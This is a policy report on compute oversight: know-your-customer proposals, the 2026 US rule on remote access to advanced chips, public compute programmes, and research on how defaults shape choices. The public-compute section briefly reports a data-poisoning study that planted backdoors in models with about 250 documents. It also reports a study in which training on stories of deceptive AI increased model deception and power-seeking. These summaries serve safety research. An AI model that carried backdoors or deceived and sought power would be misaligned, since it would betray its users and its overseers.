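Know-your-customer checks come from banks, which use them to establish whose money they are handling. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes requiring cloud companies to run similar checks. A provider would verify any customer that used more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report any such customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. It would also refuse large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations under trade restrictions.

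They advised against barring Chinese customers. A ban would take business from American providers and push China towards its own chips or other suppliers. Without a ban, the US could still cut off access later if a danger appeared, but this argument works only if someone is monitoring for such dangers and is willing to cut off access.

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by dividing a job among several providers. Heim and Egan suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

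President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, adopted part of the idea. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if the model could help malicious hackers. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to identify their customers. The department published its proposal in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later, so the proposal produced no evidence of how well such checks work.

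### Megaspeed and the rental gap

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By contrast, a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to buy advanced chips wherever it is, according to guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, but could apparently rent the same chips from a nearby data centre without one.

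Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing chips appear in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In May 2025 officials asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected its premises, and the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation. Megaspeed told reporters that its business is lawful, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

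Megaspeed could have kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, which US rules seemed to allow, or shipped them on to China, which the rules did not allow. Nvidia's sales records would look the same in both cases, so it is hard to tell from outside which happened.

The Trump administration had resisted new limits on remote access. In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. BIS released a rule the following week.

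### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule took effect on November 19, but BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual credit as a sign of disagreement within the government. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS wants to stop adversaries from using rented compute to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or upset military balances.

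Its main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Under export law, knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable. BIS will consider applications case by case.

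**Restricted customers** are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted. The rule also covers access provided "for" such a company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS includes a data centre customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models. This category is very broad, and a data centre would have trouble identifying everyone in it.

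**The threshold.** The 12 million figure is a sum over chips, so the arithmetic is short:

- An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second.
- Its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A data centre can therefore give restricted customers at most 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. Fewer of Nvidia's newer chips are needed to cross it: 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). The H200 has the same score as the H100 despite its faster memory.

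At 40 percent of their top speed, 758 H100s would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, a tenth of the amount at which Executive Order 14110 would have required a report. That is too little to train a leading model in reasonable time. On the assumptions used earlier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same chips could serve about three million occasional users. The threshold therefore restricts a developer training a new model much more than a company running a modest chatbot.

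BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share work as one system, even if their only link is digital. Suppose a Spanish operator rents 500 H100s in Madrid, or 7.9 million TPP, to a Chinese company. It then rents 300 more in Lisbon to a second Chinese company and balances the load between the two sites. This brings the total to 12.7 million TPP, so suppliers need a licence to provide the operator's next chips.

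**Duties on suppliers.** A supplier must obtain the results of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls those customers, and be able to give those results to BIS. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Even when no licence is needed, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

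**Duties on operators.** The Spanish operator also needs authorisation to turn chips it already owns over to restricted customers above the threshold, whether it imported the chips or bought them second-hand. American-owned operators abroad get no exception. Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions," according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Applying by that date is not enough.

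Exporting advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now requires a licence for any use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Suppliers that send BIS monthly reports don't need a licence if the recipient is an American company or has an American parent. An American cloud company building in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one.

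A data centre may exceed the threshold if it uses the extra compute only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption spares online shops and social media companies, but it is hard to police because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and running a chatbot. It depends on the kind of workload classification that Heim and colleagues thought feasible but open to evasion.

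Chinese companies still have one large route to computing power, which is renting chips in American data centres. Those chips have never been exported, so section 744.24 does not by its terms stop the rentals. The US government could at least question the providers there directly, as Egan and Heim recommended.

### Why inference is harder to police

A large training run is one enormous job for one customer, while inference consists of many tiny jobs for many people, any one of which may be harmful. At the earlier figure of 98 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1,000-token answer takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations uses as much computation as a trillion answers. Measuring computing use can therefore reveal a training run of that size, but not the one answer that helps somebody build a weapon.

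Someone would have to read that answer to judge it, and the company that rents out the chips usually can't. Its customers may be banks or hospitals that chose it partly because it doesn't look at their data. Several businesses may also sit between the chips and the user. For example, a cloud company rents machines to a firm that runs an open-weight model, and that firm sells access to an app developer whose users it doesn't know. The November rule makes chip suppliers look two layers down this chain, to the data centre's customers, and in principle further. Whoever runs the model can more easily check what people ask it to do.

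Inference is also easier than training to split across data centres. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, which favours keeping them close together, but different users' questions can be processed separately. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators and send each user to whichever operator had spare capacity. Each operator would be under the threshold, but the company would have 14,000 chips in total. BIS might argue that the company had linked the data centres by balancing the load itself, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips.

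Most legal thresholds don't count inference. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models by a training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A model below these thresholds stays below them however many chips it runs on. Egan and Heim also left inference out of their proposal, but noted that overseeing it might become a policy tool later.

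The November rule does cover inference, because it counts the capacity a customer can use rather than the operations in a training run. But this makes the rule less precise. Apart from the recommender exemption and the case-by-case review of licences, it applies regardless of what the compute is for, as do the controls on selling chips. Controls on renting were supposed to be more precise than controls on sales, but BIS has so far made little use of that precision.

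### Objections and the dispute over legal authority

The sharpest legal dispute is about whether past exports needed a licence. BIS maintains that an older section of the regulations, 744.23, has since 2023 required a licence for exporting chips to a data centre abroad if a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many of them had relied on BIS's own published position that computing services were outside the regulations. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable, which seems to understate their weakness.

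It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to do all of this. WilmerHale points out that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The House passed the bill, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reported that it had been stuck in the Senate for more than ten months. BIS then went ahead without it. The agency does have an argument, because it still attaches the licence to the chips and export regulations already treat a change in how someone uses an item abroad as a transfer. A court would have to decide whether renting time on a chip that never moves is such a change or simply a service. If BIS loses, Congress could restore the control by passing the bill.

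Nvidia has warned chip buyers that the bill could expose them and Nvidia to legal risk. Foreign cloud companies fear losing revenue, and *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one comment that Nvidia's own restrictions "will definitely hurt business." China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. For example, a Spanish company that rents machines in Spain to a Chinese customer may need permission from the US government because the chips contain American technology.

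Egan and Heim's objection to a ban also still applies. Customers who can't rent under American rules may go to suppliers that keep no records for American officials. Few such suppliers have comparable chips for now, which makes the rules harder to avoid, but how long this lasts depends on how fast Huawei and others catch up.

### Early signs of effect

In early November, before the rule came out, Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their business must come from outside China. It has since required them to join its chip-tracking system to keep their partner status. The quota is much looser than the rule. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet the quota, even though that is more than six times the federal threshold.

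Renters may already be moving to other regions, as Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot was apparently trying to get access to chips in Europe. This would avoid the blanket licence requirement in Southeast Asia, but section 744.24 would still cover the company because it applies worldwide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres in the country will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The US has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

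*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that black-market prices for a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by November 9. Prices would rise if renting became harder and companies turned to smuggled chips instead. But November 9 was a week before the rule, and the publicity around Megaspeed could also have raised prices by frightening off dealers.

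There is almost no evidence yet about the rule's effects. By December 5 it had been in force for 16 days, and no public figures showed how many licences BIS had granted or refused, or whether Chinese companies were renting less computing power. The case for controlling rentals is based on what providers are able to do, and nobody has yet measured what happens when a government requires them to do it. The February deadline should produce the first useful figures, if BIS publishes them.

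## Widening access through public computing power

As well as restricting the sale and rental of chips, governments can buy or subsidise computing power for people who could not otherwise afford it. This can change which uses of AI people develop without governments first having to persuade any company to change its priorities.

### The argument from concentration

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Few organisations can pay for enough of it to train a leading model. The few that can pay decide which models get built, and they have to consider revenue. Projects such as a language model for Cornish, or a study of how attackers might sabotage commercial models, need a backer with other motives. A public body that gives away computing time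 can choose projects for reasons other than revenue.

Universities have fallen far behind industry. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. It also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

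One weakness in the argument is that the companies that own the chips rent many of them out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at under 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Researchers therefore seem to be held back more by a lack of money than by a lack of willing sellers, and a grant for cloud time might help them as much as a public supercomputer would. But money may not be enough when supply is tight. FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* quotes Nvidia's finance chief telling investors that the clouds were sold out.

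### How four programmes allocate compute

**United States.** The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on federally funded machines with company donations. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an assessment by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, put the original machines at about 5,000 H100s, with 3.3 million hours of GPU or server time set aside for AI projects. Only researchers at US institutions can apply. If a good proposal needs more time than a machine has available, the project gets part of its request or moves to another machine, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

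OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that requests reached nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year. That is about 30 times the hours CSET counted, although the pilot added machines later. The new federal money will close little of that gap. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $35 million award for a centre to coordinate NAIRR and support its users. NSF also plans to spend about $100 million on up to ten regional hubs, but according to CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026), this will pay for coordination and training, and the hubs' partners must find the hardware.

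The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is built around Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, ministers have promised an extra £1 billion to expand public capacity twentyfold by 2030. First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours and small companies up to 20,000.

The UK government's *AI open access call* offered larger awards in 2026, of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours each, from a total of 8 million. Each applicant had to review up to five proposals from a separate pool, so that their scores could not affect their own ranking. Officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier had first claim on the compute, and the middle tier shared what was left, with a partial lottery if there was not enough. In every Isambard-AI call so far, applicants have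 asked for more compute than was available, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

**European Union.** The EU has 19 AI factories, which give small companies and startups free support, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, wants private consortia to build as many as seven much larger gigafactories, and public bodies would buy computing time from them. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) gives the budget as up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. Researchers, public authorities, startups and larger companies are all meant to have access. There are no gigafactories yet. Construction was due to start in 2027, but EuroHPC JU has since extended the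 tender, which now has a deadline in February 2027.

In India, the IndiaAI Mission subsidises the use of chips that cloud companies list on a government portal. New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports a price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per GPU-hour. Startups, small businesses, researchers and government agencies can apply. The state covers 40 percent of the cost of most work and the full cost of work on foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on), according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

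India seems to be offering more chips than applicants are using. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted just over 300 users in February, with 15,114 of roughly 40,000 GPUs in use, and suggested that bureaucracy might be slowing people down. The government was nevertheless looking to add another 25,000 GPUs. Spending has also been slow. The mission had received 401 crore rupees (4 billion) by early 2026, under 4 percent of its approved ceiling, according to veda.ng (2026), a personal website that tracks the programme.

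### Isambard-AI beside OpenAI

A GH200 has about the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so Isambard-AI's GH200s are equivalent to roughly 5,448 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1,743,000 H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

- Ratio: 1,743,000 ÷ 5,448 ≈ 320.
- Isambard-AI's capacity in a year: 5,448 × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours.
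- Time OpenAI's chips would take to supply the same: 47.7 million ÷ 1,743,000 ≈ 27 hours.

About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, so the ratio for research alone is closer to 160. On the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would occupy the whole of Isambard-AI for about a year and a half. The largest award in the 2026 call would cover 2 percent of that run. Even 20 machines the size of Isambard-AI would only match the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

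Public compute on this scale cannot produce a rival to the leading models, but a lot of useful research needs far less computing power. For example, one Isambard-AI project used eight GPUs for two days to map air pollution across the UK at high resolution.

Public computing power can also support some safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic used Isambard-AI to study poisoning, in which an attacker plants text online in the hope that developers will train on it. They trained models of different sizes on data containing malicious documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. The number hardly depended on the size of the model, although people had expected larger models to need proportionally more.

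Smaller experiments are less helpful for studying dangers that appear only in the most capable models. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official quoted by FedScoop, accepts that the agency will be "priced out" of the very highest end. She wants researchers to have good access one level down, within "shooting distance". The gap is growing quickly, as OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold in two years.

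### Who received the compute, and what came of it

Most of the published evidence comes from the programmes themselves. The University of Bristol counts around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in Isambard-AI's first year, and Bruch gives about 900 research teams and educators for NAIRR's first two and a half years. These numbers show demand for the compute, but not how much of the work would have happened anyway. The poisoning study, for example, might well have been run on other chips, since Anthropic was a partner.

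A better example of neglected work is a study by Geodesic Research, again with the AI Security Institute, which tested whether stories about deceptive machines make a model more deceptive. This required training models from scratch on data that included invented articles and fiction about AI. Portrayals of AI behaving badly increased deception and power-seeking, while positive portrayals reduced them. The positive material had a strong effect even at only 0.1 percent of the data. The University of Bristol says that OpenAI has since used the study's datasets in its own experiments.

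NAIRR does not seem to have spread compute much beyond the universities that already had most of it. OpenMined reports that 69 percent of first-year requests came from R1 universities, the American category for the most research-intensive institutions. Allen and Taufer found that these universities supplied about 71 percent of the users of earlier national computing resources between 2014 and 2023. Requests and users are different measures, but the figures are close. Smaller colleges have less of the staff and time needed to write a strong proposal.

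NSF planned to evaluate the pilot in the 2026 fiscal year, using interviews, documents and descriptive statistics. The evaluation would cover a single topic area, such as trustworthy AI or human health, and ask either what lessons the pilot offered or what early breakthroughs it had led to. Either question could be answered without a comparison with researchers who were turned down.

The British lottery could provide one. Where chance decided between proposals of similar quality, officials could follow the winners and losers for a few years and compare what they published or built. The first projects under the 2026 call could not start before late August, so the results would be a few years away.

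### Dominant suppliers, ageing machines and favoured applicants

Much of the money goes to the companies whose dominance the programmes are meant to offset. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and most of India's next 25,000 chips will also be Nvidia's. The UK government's *Cloud access call* offers small companies up to £400,000 each in credits with approved cloud providers. In the United States, NSF lists $30 million of support from Nvidia, most of it time on Nvidia's cloud, and $20 million in credits for Microsoft's cloud. These donations are generous, but young researchers who use them learn to build on the donor's platform. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends a public-interest compute strategy that keeps shared facilities from locking their users in to one vendor.

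Private companies would have an even larger role in the gigafactories. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, calculates that the EU will pay 17 percent of the capital cost, national governments another 17 percent and the consortia 66 percent, plus all the running costs. A government could meet its share by promising to buy computing time. Lockwood thinks this looks more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional public resource.

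Ageing is a serious problem for government-owned machines. Summit, a federal supercomputer, supplied 87.5 percent of the NAIRR pilot's original capacity, and its operators were due to shut it down nine months after the pilot began. Cambridge's Dawn machine has already been replaced by Zenith, a £36 million upgrade with six times the performance, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*. Governments that rent computing power avoid this problem because the cloud company has to replace the chips, but more of the money goes to cloud companies.

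Allocation can also favour a few applicants. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies* reported that, in an early count of India's scheme, one startup, Sarvam AI, had 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs allocated and 88 percent of the subsidy. This is not necessarily a sign of capture, because training a large model takes thousands of chips at once, and dividing these 4,096 among 100 teams would give each about 41.

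The British lottery and peer review make it harder for well-connected applicants to win every time. But the same call also scores applicants on previous GPU use, which favours people who already have access. Its six priority areas include medicine, fusion and quantum technology, but not AI safety. Public allocation helps neglected research only if officials choose to favour it.

### Conditions of use

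Most of the conditions these programmes attach concern who users are and where they work. NAIRR requires users to be at American institutions in the United States. AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The gigafactory rules allow the EU to exclude foreign companies from the consortia on security grounds, according to a letter from the industry group EAIF (2026).

The UK call comes closest to governing what people do with the compute, though it does so mainly by selecting projects at the start. Responsible research is one of four selection criteria, and applicants have to explain how they would manage ethical problems. Officials can also pause a project's access, but the stated reason is to make room for urgent national work. The call's guidance does not require anyone to test a finished model for dangerous abilities or limit its release, although successful applicants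 must also accept separate terms.

A public operator could easily add stricter conditions, because it has as much control over its machines as any cloud company. But the conditions would constrain only people who depend on those machines. Dima Damen, a Bristol professor whose team has used 180,000 GPU-hours, depends on Isambard-AI enough to joke that if it goes on holiday, her students can too. A well-funded company that disliked the terms could rent chips elsewhere, so a rule about dangerous models would mainly restrict university laboratories, which are the least able to build such models.

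## How strongly default settings hold

A default leaves every option open, unlike controls on chips and computing power, which limit who can run AI at all. How much a company or regulator can achieve by changing a default therefore depends on how many people keep it. Most of the evidence on this comes from pensions, organ donation and web search.

### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses three explanations from psychology for why people keep defaults. Keeping the default takes no effort (ease). People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement). Once they think of an option as already theirs, giving it up feels like a loss, and losses tend to weigh more than equal gains (endowment). Economists add inattention, because some people never consider the question.

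A simple model puts these together. Let *g* be the gain a person expects from switching and *c* the cost of switching. Someone who thinks about the choice switches only if *g* is greater than *c*. Effort raises *c*, while endorsement and endowment lower *g* by making the default look better. If a share *φ* of people never pay attention, then:

share who switch = (1 − *φ*) × share of attentive people for whom *g* > *c*

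Take a company with 1,000 employees and a pension plan. Joining or leaving costs $250 in time and bother, a figure that the economist Taha Choukhmane used in a model of American workplace pensions. The employees differ in how they feel about the plan:

- 200 would be $400 better off in it.
- 350 would be $100 better off in it.
- 300 would be $100 better off out of it.
- 150 would be $400 better off out of it.

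Under opt-in, only the 200 employees with the most to gain sign up, so 20 percent of the company's 1,000 employees are members. Under opt-out, only the 150 with the most to lose leave, so 850 employees, or 85 percent, are members. Employees' preferences are the same in both cases. Membership differs because the other 650 employees keep whichever default the company sets.

The table varies the cost of switching and adds inattention, which is spread evenly across the four groups. The 34 percent figure is an estimate for search engine users from *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026).

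| Cost of switching | Share who never pay attention | Members under opt-in | Members under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0% | 200 | 850 |
| $50 | 0% | 550 | 550 |
| $250 | 34% | 132 | 901 |
| $50 | 34% | 363 | 703 |

Making it easy to switch removes the effect of the default completely if everyone pays attention, but if a third of employees don't, a gap of 340 members remains however simple the form is.

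### Pensions and organ donation

The best-known pension study, by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001), compared employees hired before and after a large American company began automatically enrolling new staff in its pension plan. About 49 percent of the earlier group took part, compared with 86 percent of the later group, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up. Many of the later group also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund. American law now requires most new plans of this kind to enrol staff automatically.

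Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) found an even larger contrast in organ donation. They asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82 percent did, though changing the answer took a single click. With no default, 79 percent agreed. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries, where 4 to 28 percent of people counted as consenting under opt-in systems and 86 to almost 100 percent under opt-out systems.

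Actual donations differed far less. After allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out law raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16 percent. Relatives in most countries can still refuse, whatever the register records, and a hospital must be able to recover the organ in time. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and urges governments to also invest in transplant services.

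An opt-out register may also give relatives less evidence of what the patient wanted. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite records from New England, where donors have to sign up. Hospitals there recovered organs 32 to 44 percentage points more often when the patient had registered. Part of that gap is probably because people who register tend to have families who approve. But signing up is also much stronger evidence of a patient's wishes than failing to opt out.

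### What the pooled studies show

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, an opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations compared with opt-in. In studies of yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely: 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were clearly negative. Chance differences between samples explained almost none of this variation.

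Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's default would have worked through each of the three psychological channels. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Surprisingly, ease made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch.

Journals prefer striking results, so published averages can be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that this had inflated their average, but warned that their test is unreliable when results vary so much. The problem looks more serious for nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or altering the incentives much. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence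 for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and they judged the evidence undecided. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used a different correction in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and also found an average near zero.

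These corrections depend on an assumption about unpublished results. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that both models assume true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. About 91 percent of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred on zero implies that many negative results are missing. If instead most nudges do little and a few do a lot, far fewer results may be missing. In the same two models, effects in the intended direction still average 0.26 and 0.44.

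That rebuttal is weaker than it looks, because the positive half of a bell curve has a positive average even when the whole curve is centred on zero. These figures show that some nudges work, but not that a nudge chosen in advance will. The data also mix very different interventions. The largest effect comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions, which has little in common with a pension form. For defaults, the narrower analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues is a better guide, though its average may be somewhat high.

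Government trials are less exposed to selective publication. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to public services. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in comparable journal articles. In the 2022 published version, they attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

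The 1.4 points, which people often quote as the true effect of nudging, come from trials that mostly tested letters, emails and reminders. The figure isn't an estimate for defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the only trial that changed one. They note that institutional constraints largely kept the units from trying other default changes. Changing a default requires control over the scheme itself, which a team doesn't need in order to reword a letter about it.

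### Why automatic saving adds less than expected

Most studies of defaults measure what people choose soon after the default is set. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tracked retirement savings for longer. Some of them had published the earlier, more optimistic estimates. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

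Choi and colleagues estimate that these policies raise saving by 0.6 percent of income in the long run. Extrapolating from the first year, as readers of early research might have done, suggests an effect of 2.6 percent. For someone who earns $50,000, the two estimates amount to $300 and $1,300 a year.

Part of the difference comes from employees without automatic enrolment, who gradually signed up or raised their contributions themselves. Choukhmane found the same in 46 other plans. Among workers who stayed with their employer, automatic enrolment stopped adding to total contributions after the first year, so the default had mainly brought forward a decision many would have made anyway.

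Job changes reduced savings further. Many employees left before they had a full right to their employer's contributions, so they forfeited some of that money. Those who left also withdrew 42 percent of the savings in their accounts. The default put money into the plan but did not stop people from withdrawing it when they changed jobs.

Employees also turned down the automatic increases far more often than earlier work had suggested. Across 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. An influential older estimate of 85 percent acceptance mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due, without data on whether the increase took place. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance was about 60 percent. When Choi and colleagues assumed the Vanguard rates, the estimated effect in the firms with automatic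 increases rose by only 0.4 percent of income.

Nine firms are a small sample, and the exact figure could easily differ elsewhere, but early withdrawal is common. In a much larger set of plans, with over two million participants, 40 percent of departing workers cashed out everything.

### Inertia, preference and inexperience in web search

When most people keep a software default, it may be because they have forgotten about it, like it, or have never tried anything else. These explanations call for different policies, and market share alone doesn't show which one applies. For example, Google has about 90 percent of the world's web searches and pays $26 billion a year for default positions on browsers and Android devices, but it maintains that people use it because it is better.

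Allcott and colleagues tested this with American desktop users in spring 2024, randomly assigning them to different offers. A browser extension recorded the searches of the 1,461 people who completed the study, almost all of whom initially used Google.

Preference explains a large part of Google's share. When one group had to state which search engine they wanted and received instructions for setting it, only 1.2 percent of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing. In another group, which was offered $25 to use Bing for two weeks, about a quarter of searches still went to Google.

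Inexperience with Bing explains some of people's apparent preference for Google. Of the people who accepted money to use Bing for two weeks, 33 percent kept it when they could then choose freely. Those who accepted may already have cared less about Google, so it is fairer to compare everyone who was offered money with the group that only had to choose a search engine. In the final week, Bing had 22 percent of searches in the group offered money and 2.5 percent in the other. Most of those who stayed with Bing and answered a survey said it was better than they had expected.

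A third group showed inertia. Its members could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back. Two months later, 46 percent of those who had accepted were still using Bing. When Allcott and colleagues surveyed people who had stayed, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 percent said they preferred Bing.

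In the fitted model, switching costs less than a cent per fortnight, and 34 percent of users are permanently inattentive. Inertia in this market therefore comes almost entirely from inattention, and a simpler settings menu would do very little to reduce it.

Allcott and colleagues used the model to predict the effects of several policies. A screen that makes new Chrome users choose a search engine would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because people would choose what they know. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points but leave users worse off by $73 a year each, since many who strongly prefer Google would not get round to switching back. Starting everyone on Bing and showing the choice screen later, once they had tried it, would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users almost no worse off.

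These predictions apply to desktop browsers, and people who take paid surveys may respond unusually strongly to small payments. Microsoft supplied data for part of the study, and three of the study's five authors used to work at Microsoft Research. But the comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't depend on the model.

### When a default is strong, weak or reversed

People are most likely to keep a default when they care little about the choice, trust whoever set the default and rarely have a reason to look at it. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in consumer purchases than elsewhere. Making a default harder to leave should also strengthen it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. When opting out is this hard, the number of people who keep the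 default is weak evidence of what they want.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found in four experiments that the advantage of a default was trivial or absent when people had longer to decide. Strong preferences also weaken defaults. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether people follow a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether anyone told them about the nudge. If that holds for defaults, a company could disclose a default without losing much of its effect.

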